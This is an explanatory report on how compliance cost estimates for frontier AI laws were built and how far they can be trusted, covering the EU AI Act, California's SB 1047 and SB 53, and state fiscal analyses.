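# Compliance cost estimates for frontier AI laws: how the figures were built and how far to trust them

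## What compliance cost estimates measure and which laws they concern

A compliance cost estimate is a forecast of what companies will spend to obey a law. Since 2021, when the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act, governments, research groups, trade associations and AI developers have produced such estimates for laws on advanced AI. Their figures vary widely. One study estimates that compliance costs less than 1.4% of the investment in a model, while another estimates that the AI Act will cost €31 billion.

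Both figures could be correct, because the first is a share of one developer's spending on one model, the second is a total for a whole economy, and they concern different parts of the Act. Published figures often differ because they measure different things, which is easy to miss when comparing only the headline numbers.

### Kinds of cost

Compliance cost is what a regulated company spends, in money and staff time, to meet a law's requirements. Enforcement cost is what public bodies and courts spend to administer and enforce the law. Indirect cost is any other loss that results from the law, such as from a delayed release, lost investment or a company's move abroad. A single requirement can produce all three. If a law requires an outside audit before a model goes on sale, the auditor's fee is a compliance cost, the salary of the official who reads the audit report is an enforcement cost,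 and the revenue the developer loses while waiting is an indirect cost.

Fines are not a compliance cost, because a company that obeys the law never pays them. But the threat of a very large fine may well lead a company to spend more on lawyers and paperwork than the law strictly requires, and a compliance cost estimate should include that extra spending.

Compliance costs can be one-off, such as the cost of first writing a company's safety procedures, or recurring, usually every year. Some duties in AI laws must be met again for each new model, so their yearly cost depends on how often a developer releases one.

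The baseline is what companies would do and spend if the law did not exist, and incremental cost is compliance cost minus that spending. Suppose a law requires a developer to employ five model evaluators, who each cost €200,000 a year, and to spend €100,000 once on new documentation. The developer already employs four evaluators. In the first year, the compliance cost is €1.1 million (five salaries plus the documentation), but the incremental cost is only €300,000 (one salary plus the documentation). Over five years, the compliance cost is €5.1 million and the incremental cost is €1.1 million.

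All four figures are correct. The figure of €1.1 million appears twice, once as the full cost of one year and once as the incremental cost of five years, so two matching estimates may measure different things.

The arithmetic is easy in the example because the baseline is given, but in practice nobody can observe it. The developer may have hired its four evaluators because it expected the law, in which case some of their salaries are a cost of the law. Or, without the law, it might have dismissed two of them in a bad year. An opponent of a law can make it look expensive by assuming that companies would otherwise do nothing about safety, and a supporter can make it look nearly free by assuming that companies would have kept every voluntary commitment indefinitely.

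### Who produces the figures

An impact assessment is an official study of a proposed law's expected costs and benefits. For EU laws, Commission staff write it before the Commission adopts a major proposal, to help it choose among policy options. The Commission's guidelines require staff to consider the effects on businesses, citizens and public authorities, and to quantify those effects where they can. Because the assessment is written so early, it can miss provisions added later. For example, the AI Act's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the Council and the Parliament added one during negotiations, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. An assessment of the original proposal therefore could not have estimated the cost of that chapter.

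A fiscal analysis estimates how a bill or ballot measure would affect public budgets. In California, the staff of the legislature's appropriations committees write one for bills that affect state finances, so that members can decide whether the state can afford them. The Legislative Analyst's Office, a nonpartisan adviser to the legislature, does similar work on ballot measures. These analysts have to count the government's costs and revenues, but they don't have to estimate what companies such as Google or OpenAI will spend on compliance.

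The remaining figures come from interested parties, in commissioned studies, think tank reports or letters to committees. These parties want to influence a vote or win an amendment, and no rule specifies what they must count. They include both supporters and opponents of legislation, and advocacy groups as well as businesses. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became California's frontier AI law, lists three advocacy groups as sponsors and the developer Anthropic as a supporter. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended. The committee also warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. This is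 a common problem with letters, which can keep circulating after the clause they object to has been removed.

### The laws

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to AI systems based on how they are used. Examples in the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, include software that sorts job applications, systems that score exams or credit, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. The rules have no threshold for company size or computing power, so a three-person startup selling recruitment software can fall under them. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and put the system through a conformity check before sale. They also need a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for meeting the legal requirements. Article 99, reproduced in its current form in Eduverse's *Remedies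 and penalties*, allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

In late 2026 most companies still have no high-risk duties to meet. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the date to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, follow on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The dates moved partly because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that spell out what the duties mean in practice. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management systems, according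 to European Parliament Research. Anyone who estimated the cost of the high-risk rules before then had to guess at much of the detail.

The Act treats general-purpose AI models, those able to do many different tasks, separately from the systems that companies build on them. It sorts these models partly by training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used in training. Commission guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Article 51, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that place it in the top tier, called models with systemic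 risk. Its provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Article 101 in the Commission's online text sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million.

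The Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security covers only those with systemic risk. In *From Code to Compliance*, Prović (2025) expected most providers to use the Code, because those who choose another route may face closer scrutiny. Prović is a policy officer at the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Signing the Code does not create a legal presumption of conformity. Only formal European standards do, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The Code has no fines of its own, but the Commission must take commitments under it into account when setting fines under the Act.

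It is unclear exactly how many companies the safety chapter covers. Its drafters had 5 to 15 providers in mind, while Prović estimated that about 33 models were above the compute threshold in mid-2025. The two counts are not directly comparable because one provider can have several models, but Prović still saw a gap between the intended and actual scope. This difference matters a great deal for an estimate of total cost.

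California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. It matters here because it attracted many of the cost claims that people still quote. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power, as well as some versions fine-tuned at a cost of more than $10 million. Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down fully, and write a detailed safety protocol. The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined by reference to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes. It would also have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, to have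 an independent audit every year.

SB 1047 allowed civil penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. On a $100 million training run, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million, before any damages. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to take steps such as checking customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model, so a complete cost estimate would have to include companies that develop no models themselves.

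SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the narrower successor. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, as his office announced that day, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. All covered developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

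Two things keep SB 53's incremental cost down. First, a developer that already publishes a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model, can put the required information there. Second, the legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that amendments removed independent audits due to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. A narrower law is cheaper to comply with, but it also covers less. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that a hack involving OpenAI fell outside SB 53.

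California is still working out how to apply parts of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer and colleagues, treats the level of detail in developers' frameworks as one of the choices still to make, and more detail presumably means more staff time. New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws too, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. In 2026 Newsom also signed separate California laws that set standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026). An estimate for SB 53 alone would not include the costs of complying with these other laws.

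### Questions to put to any figure

1. Whose cost is it? It may fall on developers, on companies that use their models, on the state, or on investors and customers.
2. Which version of the law did the author price? The date of the estimate is often enough to tell. A figure for SB 53 from early summer 2025 may include audits that the final law does not require.
3. Which baseline did the author use? Where an estimate has none, it is safest to read the figure as full compliance cost, with nothing taken off for work that companies already do.
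4. What is the unit? Costs per company, per model and per AI system are different things, and so are a yearly cost and a five-year total.
5. How did the author scale it up? Going from one company to an economy takes a count of the companies or systems affected, and that count may be shakier than the cost per unit.
6. What is the figure compared with? A $1 million bill is 1% of a $100 million training run and could finish off a small startup. A percentage also changes with the denominator, which might be the cost of training, a research budget or total revenue.
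7. What does it leave out? Indirect costs are hard to measure, so authors often omit them. The benefits of a law, such as accidents that never happen, are not part of a compliance cost at all.

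## Checking whose cost is counted: California's fiscal analyses

California's legislature published official dollar figures for both of its frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. The figures come from fiscal analyses, which cover only public spending. For example, the Assembly Appropriations Committee's (2025) figure for SB 53 includes eight new posts at the state's Department of Justice but no posts at AI companies, so it is not an estimate of the compliance cost.

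State spending and company spending can move in opposite directions, so an estimate of the state's costs isn't even a rough guide to the compliance cost. A law that makes each developer hire an outside auditor costs the state very little, since the developer pays the auditor. If the state employed the auditors instead, its costs would rise and the developers' costs would fall, for the same audits.

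### How California makes a fiscal analysis

The figures start with estimates from the agencies that would have to carry out the bill. Each agency tells the appropriations committee how many people it would need to hire, what it would pay contractors, and what its one-time costs would be. As it stood on 30 April 2024, SB 1047 would have created CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for AI research, and a Frontier Model Division in the California Department of Technology to oversee developers. The department told the Senate Appropriations Committee that it would need 26 posts for the two, 24 of them permanent, according to the analyses reprinted by CalMatters, a California news outlet.

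Committee staff then review what the agencies send, note which public fund would pay (usually the General Fund, the state's main account), and add their own caveats. For SB 53, the Government Operations Agency estimated $2.5 million for a consortium to plan CalCompute, but could not break the figure down. Staff printed it next to a looser range, from the high hundreds of thousands to the low millions of dollars.

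In these analyses, "minor and absorbable" costs are ones an agency can cover from its existing budget. A "cost pressure" is spending that a bill does not order but makes harder to avoid later, such as money for busier courts. "Significant" can mean a small sum. Senate staff called SB 1047's effect on the courts significant if new cases took 50 hours or more, which comes to about $52,000 at their estimate of about $8,300 a day to run a courtroom.

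Bills that would cost the state more than a set amount go to the suspense file, a list the committee works through in a single hearing so members can weigh the bills against one another and against the money available. The committee can pass a bill, amend it or hold it, and a held bill goes no further. The Senate committee held two technology policy bills from 2019, AB 1576 and SB 752. In 2024 the Legislative Analyst's Office forecast a General Fund deficit in the tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, so even a few million dollars a year could count against a bill.

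An agency has a reason to overestimate the cost of a bill, because its estimate is in effect the starting point for a later budget request, but it has a reason to underestimate if it wants the bill to survive the suspense file. Staff can question a number, but they mostly depend on the agency for the information behind it.

The federal equivalent is a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office. The office normally writes one only after a full committee has approved a bill, so a 2026 frontier AI bill that has not reached that stage probably won't have one.

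### SB 1047: the estimate that outlived the Division

In May 2024 the Department of Technology told the Senate committee that it expected SB 1047's Division and CalCompute together to cost it more than $7 million to start and more than $9 million a year after that.

The other costs were small. Developers would have had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so staff estimated the cost of perjury trials and jail terms. They calculated that four two-day trials a year would cost the courts $66,400, and that sentencing one person a year to three years in county jail would cost counties $87,000. Yet staff put the possible cost to counties in the hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which implies about three convictions a year. That seems high, since another Senate committee thought only a handful of organizations could then train a model large enough for the bill to cover.

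On 16 May the committee passed the bill 5–0, with amendments that removed some of the Division's tasks. Staff then revised the estimate, replacing the dollar figures for the Department of Technology with "significant" one-time and ongoing costs. Staff repeated that wording in the analysis for the Senate's floor vote five days later. The original figures appear only in the committee's first version.

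The April text also let the Division charge developers fees to cover its reasonable administrative costs, including a fee for filing a certification. The money would have gone into a special fund that the Division could spend only with the legislature's approval. Staff did not deduct this income and listed the department's costs as General Fund spending. That was cautious budgeting, because the Division would presumably have had to hire people before it collected much. But the fees could have shifted some of the cost from the state to developers, making it a compliance cost. If the Division had cost $5 million a year and five developers had split that equally, each would have paid $1 million and the state's net cost would have been zero.

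The Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated the cost of the 3 July version of the bill. By then, the bill placed the Division in the Government Operations Agency, under a new Board of Frontier Models. The table compares the committee's figures with those from the Senate and from the Assembly's analysis of the final text. All the figures come from the documents that CalMatters reprints.

| Cost | Senate committee, May 2024 (text of 30 April) | Assembly committee, 7 August 2024 (text of 3 July) | Assembly floor analysis (text of 22 August) |
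|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | Over $7 million once, then over $9 million a year, including CalCompute | $5 million to $10 million a year for the Division and the Board | Unknown but potentially significant, for the Board and regulations |
| CalCompute | Included above | $7.5 million in the first year, then $7.4 million a year | Potentially significant, if the legislature funds it |
| Attorney General's department | No figure | High hundreds of thousands to low millions a year | Unknown but potentially significant |
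| Labor Commissioner | No figure | Unknown | Unknown |
| Courts | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| County jails | Hundreds of thousands a year | Not listed | Not listed |
| Developers | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

A figure of "up to $10 million a year" for SB 1047 is therefore the upper end of one line item in the August analysis. With CalCompute, the total after the first year was $12.4 million to $17.4 million, excluding enforcement. The comparable figure in May was a little over $9 million, so even the low end had grown by about a third. One likely reason is that the July text gave the state more to do. For example, it added the Board and required the Division to update the rules on which models the bill covered every year.

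CalCompute made up between 43% and 60% of that total. The Department of Technology expected to spend $508,000 on two temporary posts in the first year, $6 million on outside consultants and $1 million on training state employees in generative AI. After that it planned for 16 more posts at $3.7 million a year, $3 million for consultants and $700,000 for training. None of this was for supervising developers, so the enforcement cost of SB 1047 excludes CalCompute and comes to the $5 million to $10 million for the Division and the Board, plus whatever the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner and the courts would have spent.

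The 16 posts come to about $231,000 each. The department warned against using that rate to price the safety staff that a developer would need. It found generative AI specialists hard to hire because private employers often paid two or three times as much and could add bonuses and stock options. It budgeted so much for consultants for the same reason.

Later in August 2024, the Assembly removed the Frontier Model Division. Developers would send their compliance statements to the Attorney General, and the Government Operations Agency would write the regulations, with the Board's approval. CalCompute shrank to a plan for a computing cluster that would go ahead only if the legislature funded it. In their floor analyses, Assembly staff replaced the $5 million to $10 million with an "unknown but potentially significant" cost and dropped the dollar figures for CalCompute and the Attorney General's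 department.

The state's costs probably fell, since it no longer had to staff a permanent division or run a computing cluster. But nobody published a new total, so the size of the drop is unknown. One of the developers' costs rose, because the final text required annual independent audits from 2026, two years earlier than the July text.

The Senate's final floor analysis, dated 28 August 2024, described the amended bill correctly but reprinted the fiscal estimate of 7 August. That estimate included $5 million to $10 million a year for a Division that the bill no longer created. Anyone who relied on the most recent Senate document would therefore have quoted the wrong cost.

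The same documents also contain claims about what companies would pay, but no figures or calculations to support them. Assembly staff called the requirements "not onerous" and denied that they would create exorbitant costs for startups. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce predicted "high compliance costs". The Chamber also has a separate study of the bill.

### SB 53: from estimate to budget request

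The Assembly Appropriations Committee published its analysis of SB 53 on 20 August 2025, based on the bill's 17 July text. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, had the largest ongoing cost. It expected to spend about $1.1 million in the 2025–26 fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, on outside consultants and eight posts for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The department told the committee that it would need new money to implement the bill.

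The Government Operations Agency's $2.5 million figure for the CalCompute consortium was a total for the whole project, which was due to end by 1 January 2027. It left out members' expenses, which staff put at no more than the low tens of thousands of dollars. Staff gave no total for the courts, where an hour costs about $1,000, or for the Labor Commissioner, who would handle some whistleblower cases. They also could not say what the University of California might spend if it ran CalCompute.

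Two weeks later the legislature amended the bill substantially. The July text required developers to report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General. Under the enacted law, they report them to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also receives the summaries of internal-use risks. The amendments also dropped the independent audits.

These changes affect public and private costs differently. Moving the incident reports from one agency to another changes which agency needs the staff, but a developer has to write much the same report whoever receives it. Dropping the audits saves developers an annual auditor's fee from 2030 but saves the state very little, because the Attorney General would have received only a short summary of each audit. So the August estimate can't show how much cheaper the amendments made the law for companies.

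A later floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025) estimated the costs of the September text. Staff expected Cal OES to spend perhaps the low millions of dollars a year, plus a possibly significant one-time amount to build the reporting system. They estimated that the Department of Technology, which must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. They no longer had a firm figure for the Department of Justice, but expected costs of at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars if it hired people to enforce the law. The estimate for the CalCompute consortium stayed at $2.5 million.

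In the other chamber, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) summarized the September text but reprinted the August estimate, in which the Department of Justice still runs the incident reporting system. As with SB 1047, two official documents about the same version of a bill gave different estimates. Checking which tasks an estimate assigns to which agency is safer than relying on the document's date.

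The Governor's budget proposal for 2026–27 shows what the agencies asked for once the law had passed. The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), for a hearing on 5 March, lists two requests:

- Cal OES asked for two posts and $618,000 a year.
- The Department of Justice asked for eight posts, with $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year after that.

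The total is about $2.8 million in the first year and $2.7 million a year after that. Cal OES asked for less than the September forecast, which had put its continuing costs in the low millions. The Administration told budget staff that late amendments had kept Cal OES's costs out of the earlier analysis. That is true of the August analysis, but the September one included them.

The Department of Justice's request is harder to explain. Budget staff found it roughly consistent with earlier estimates, and it matches the August estimate almost exactly, including the eight posts. But the August estimate included setting up the reporting system and reviewing incidents, which the final law assigns to Cal OES. Budget staff did not record an explanation. The department may need the same number of people for enforcement and whistleblower reports, or it may have kept its original number after losing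 part of the work.

The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's agenda for 28 May 2026 included a proposal to approve both requests without changes. The amounts are still only proposed, since the annual Budget Act determines what the agencies receive. The CalCompute section of the law takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it, according to the text on CounselStack. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, likewise says that the consortium cannot form before then. The $2.5 million for CalCompute is therefore an optional cost and should not be included in a total for enforcing SB 53.

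### Initiative 25-0034: a regulator that companies pay for

So far, taxpayers have been expected to provide most of the money. A proposed ballot measure, initiative 25-0034, would have made developers pay instead. It would have created a seven-member California AI Safety Commission with its own staff. The commission would have registered frontier AI companies, reviewed their plans for preventing harm, and in some circumstances delayed increases in their systems' capabilities.

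California never voted on the measure. Alexander Oldham filed it on 1 December 2025, the state cleared it for signature gathering on 5 February 2026, and it was withdrawn on 26 February, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. The fiscal analysis is still useful because it shows how a public cost can become a compliance cost.

The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) and the state's Director of Finance estimated in a joint letter of 20 January 2026 that the commission would increase state costs by tens of millions of dollars a year. They expected fees, assessments and penalties from the regulated companies to cover most of that. Companies would first pay a registration fee based on their California revenue. They would then pay an annual assessment of up to 0.5% of that revenue or, in some cases, an amount based on their spending on AI research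 and development in the state. If the registration fees did not cover the commission's setup costs, the state could lend it up to $10 million from the General Fund, which the commission would have to repay with interest.

For a company with $10 billion in California revenue, the assessment would be at most:

$10 billion × 0.005 = $50 million a year

Only California revenue counts. A company with $10 billion in worldwide revenue, 15% of it from California, would pay at most $7.5 million, which is 0.5% of $1.5 billion. The 0.5% rate is also a maximum. If the commission cost $30 million a year and charged only enough to cover that, and the companies it regulated had $20 billion in combined California revenue, the rate would be 0.15%. A company with $10 billion in California revenue would then pay $15 million.

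In this example, the companies' assessments are a compliance cost, and they fund the commission's $30 million enforcement cost. Adding the two would give $60 million, which counts the same $30 million twice. An estimate of the total cost to society should include either the assessments or the spending they fund, but not both. An estimate of the cost to companies should include the assessments. The same applies to other regulators that developers fund, such as the office that New York's frontier AI law creates.

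The assessment would also have been only part of a company's costs. The company would have had to write the protection plan, notify the commission before expanding a system's capabilities, and respond to audits. The Legislative Analyst's Office did not estimate the cost of that work. It also could not predict how many companies the commission would regulate, so even the public cost is uncertain.

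The letter mentions indirect costs once. The analysts wrote that California companies might change their research or investment plans in response to the measure, and that if this affected profits or jobs in the state, it would affect tax revenue. Because they were concerned with state revenue, they would have counted a company's lost profit only to the extent that the state lost tax on it. The short fiscal summary that the California Secretary of State published for the signature drive covers the commission's costs and the fees, but not this possible effect on tax revenue.

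Initiative 25-0032, a related measure, would have created a board to oversee certain nonprofit research organizations that had converted to for-profit companies. Those developing advanced AI would have needed the board's approval before substantially expanding their technology's capabilities. The official cost estimate was wide, running from millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, with a chance of reaching the low hundreds of millions. The regulated organizations would again have covered most of it. The measure failed in August 2026, according to the California Secretary of State.

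## Building a cost per system: the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment

California's analysts left out what developers would spend. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposed AI Act that April, estimates that companies would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance for each high-risk system.

The Commission based this on a study it had ordered from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. But *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated €29,277 for the same system. It also estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and have its first product assessed. The two documents use the same hours and wage rate, but their totals differ because the Commission left out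 some costs, reduced others, and expected the companies that use AI systems to pay one of them.

### The standard cost model

The standard cost model comes from the Netherlands. Governments first used it to measure paperwork and later extended it to other direct costs of compliance. In its simplest form, it is one multiplication:

cost = time per task × hourly wage × times per year × number of companies

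Suppose a law makes 1,000 companies file a report twice a year, and each report takes three hours of work at €32 an hour. The cost is 3 × €32 × 2 × 1,000 = €192,000 a year. The first three terms give the cost per company or, for the AI Act, per AI system. The last term scales that cost up to a whole economy.

The model assumes a company of normal efficiency, so it doesn't account for firms that take unusually long to fill in a form or that automate the work. It works best for tasks of predictable length, such as filling in forms. It works less well for removing bias from a dataset, because a firm can't know how long that will take until it has looked at the data.

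Renda and colleagues used the version of the model that the German government developed with its Federal Statistical Office. The advantage of this version is its standard tables, which give a time for each kind of office activity at each level of complexity. An analyst who has no data on a new duty can break it down into familiar activities and look up how long each one takes.

### From hours to euros

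The study estimates the cost of five requirements from a White Paper that the Commission published in 2020, before it proposed the law. A company would have to check that its training data is good enough and does not lead to discrimination, keep records of how it built and tested the system, tell users what the system can and cannot do, ensure human oversight, and test the system's accuracy and its resistance to errors and attacks.

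For each requirement, Renda and colleagues listed the tasks involved and matched them to 16 standard activities, such as checking data, holding internal meetings and attending training courses. They then added any extra staff, software or outside services they thought a company would need.

| Requirement | Staff time | Staff time at €32 an hour | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86.3 hours | €2,763 | None | €2,763 |
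| Documentation and record-keeping | 37.2 hours | €1,190 | €3,200 a year for 5% of a data officer's time | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113.3 hours | €3,627 | None | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 hours | €864 | €6,400 a year for 10% of a data scientist's time; €500 for software | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79.2 hours | €2,533 | €3,200 a year for 5% of a data scientist's time; €5,000 for security testing | €10,733 |
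| All five | 343 hours | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The training data line shows how the calculation works. It covers nine tasks, of which the longest is testing, at 1,685 minutes. Deciding whether a data-driven system suits the purpose at all takes 960 minutes, and disclosing where the data came from takes 47.5 minutes. The total is 5,180.5 minutes:

5,180.5 minutes ÷ 60 = 86.34 hours

86.34 hours × €32 = €2,763

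The times for the nine tasks add up to only 4,700.5 minutes. The missing 480 minutes may be a training course, since the study allows exactly that long for staff training as part of human oversight. The difference is worth €256, which matters less to the result than whether the times are realistic. For instance, the study allows five hours to ensure the quality of the training dataset, which seems very little for a company that has not already done most of the work.

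It is also unclear how often some of the work recurs. The study lists 1,800 minutes, or €960, for answering users' questions, in a column headed "per month". The total is right if that is a year's work, but if it is a month's, the task costs €11,520 a year, more than all the other staff time in the study. Renda and colleagues call the €29,277 an annual cost, although it includes tasks that a company would do only once, such as reading the rules for the first time.

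The total is about 17% of the example system's price, but CEPS (2021) later clarified that this share applies only to companies that do none of the required work already.

### Where the inputs came from

Renda and colleagues set the minutes by judgment, based on the German tables. Nobody timed an AI company doing the work, which would have been difficult in 2021 because the law did not exist yet. They presented their estimates to companies at a workshop, sent out a questionnaire and held follow-up discussions. They held another workshop for the organizations that certify products and write standards. The only count they give of people who judged their cost estimates is the 11 who answered a survey about conformity assessment.

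The German tables also did not fit every requirement. The authors found human oversight too uncertain to estimate from the tables, because the work depends on whether a person approves every decision, reviews some afterwards or only watches for faults. They instead assumed it would take 10% of a data scientist's time, which accounts for more than four-fifths of the estimated cost of human oversight.

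The wage of €32 an hour is the EU average for the information and communication sector. Most of the experts at an October workshop thought it too low for people who work on AI. The authors kept it, arguing that the companies that objected were in richer countries and that an EU-wide estimate needs an EU-wide average. That is reasonable for an EU-wide total, but a company hiring machine learning specialists in Munich or Paris should expect to pay more. If the wage doubled to €64 and the part-time staff also cost twice as much, the cost per system would rise from €29,277 to €53,054.

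The reference system costs €170,000 to develop. This is about $200,000, the midpoint of a $100,000 to $300,000 range that the authors took from the websites of companies selling AI development and marketing services. Elsewhere they give a range that starts at $6,000. They argue that the exact price is secondary because they asked experts to judge the compliance cost for a system of that value and then used the result as a percentage.

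That argument works if compliance costs rise and fall with the price of the system. Some of them do, since a more complex system needs more testing. But it takes as long to read the law for a cheap system as for an expensive one. If compliance costs were proportional to price, the cost for a €5,000 system would be €861. That pays for 27 hours of work, compared with 343 hours plus part-time staff for the reference system. The method therefore probably underestimates the cost for cheap systems.

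The study also leaves out the fees of outside lawyers and consultants. Companies told the authors that they would need legal advice for all the requirements, and reported fees of €250 to €1,600 an hour. The authors excluded these fees because they depend too much on a company's size and preferences, and because nobody could yet estimate the hours. At those rates, 40 hours of advice would cost between €10,000 and €64,000, more than the Commission's whole estimate of €6,000 to €7,000.

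### Subtracting what companies already do

Both documents subtract the baseline. Renda and colleagues estimated it indirectly from an index of how intensively each industry uses data, because they expected data-heavy industries to be better prepared. They assumed that IT, the best-prepared industry, could avoid 50% of the cost. Transport scored 11% of IT's level on the index, so they discounted its cost by 5.6%. The average discount was 9%.

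They then assumed that other industries would catch up with IT, mostly after the law took effect, which raised the average discount to 36% by 2025. That discount lowers the cost of the reference system from €29,277 to €18,629.

Companies probably get faster with practice, but what they learn because of a law is not part of the baseline, and they have to pay for that learning before they benefit from it. By the study's own method, a company building its first high-risk system would save about 9% rather than 36%.

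### How the Commission reached €6,000 to €7,000

The European Commission started from the same five costs but treated them differently:

- It kept the costs for training data, documentation and information for users, which add up to €10,780.
- It left out the €10,733 for robustness and accuracy, because a company that follows normal business practice has to make sure that its product works anyway.
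- It moved human oversight to a separate line, at €5,000 to €8,000 a year, because the company that uses the system would usually pay for it.
- It reduced the first group by about a third for work that companies would already be doing by 2025, which gave €6,000 to €7,000.

Leaving out robustness is reasonable for accuracy, since few customers would buy recruitment software that sorts applications at random. It is less reasonable for security, because the €10,733 includes €5,000 for outside security testing, which a small company may well skip if no law requires it.

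Leaving out robustness and then taking off a third also seems to subtract the baseline twice. The study's 36% discount is an average across all five requirements, and robustness makes up 37% of their total cost. If companies already do all of the robustness work, that alone accounts for the whole discount. Without the further one-third deduction, the Commission's figure would be about €10,800. Both steps are justified only if companies already do a good deal more than the study assumed. The Commission argued that they do, because companies selling high-risk systems face a sceptical public and take extra care. That may be true, but the Commission gave no measurements.

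The Commission also treated the €6,000 to €7,000 as a one-off cost, although the documentation cost includes €3,200 a year for part of a data officer's time. Before any discount, the three requirements would cost €10,780 in the first year and €23,580 over five years if the officer stays that long.

The per-system figure for human oversight, €5,000 to €8,000 a year, doesn't account for the number of customers. It covers about a tenth of one person's time. If a developer sells the same system to 20 companies and each needs that much oversight, the companies together pay €100,000 to €160,000 a year. The developer's cost per system doesn't change, so an estimate that counts only developers would miss almost all of the spending.

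The next cost is the conformity assessment, a check made before a product is sold. Under EU product law, an authorized organization called a notified body sometimes carries it out. Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of an assessment in which the notified body examines and tests the product itself. They estimated €4,800 for the company to spend 150 hours preparing its documents and €18,200 for the notified body, a total of €23,000. For a product that already needs an assessment under another law, they halved the documentation and testing costs, which brought the total to €16,800.

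The Commission's figure of €3,000 to €7,500 comes from a different part of the study and covers only the notified body's fee for reviewing documents, at €400 an hour for one to two and a half days. The Commission left out the company's own work on those documents, estimated in the same part of the study at another €10,000 to €30,000. The study's benchmark for a laptop includes €15,000 for a notified body's review, twice the top of the Commission's range for an AI system.

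Under the proposal, providers of most high-risk systems would check their own systems rather than use a notified body. Outside assessment would be required only for AI in products that already needed it, and for remote biometric identification in public places where the provider had not applied the relevant standards. The Commission therefore had a good reason not to use the €16,800 to €23,000 figure, but checking their own systems still takes providers staff time.

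| Cost of one system | Renda and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Data, documentation and information | €10,780 | €6,000–7,000 after the discount |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Nothing for companies that follow normal practice |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | €5,000–8,000 a year, paid by the user |
| Outside conformity assessment | €16,800–23,000 | €3,000–7,500, only where the law requires one |
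| New quality management system, with first product | €193,000–330,050, then €71,400 a year | Not in the headline |

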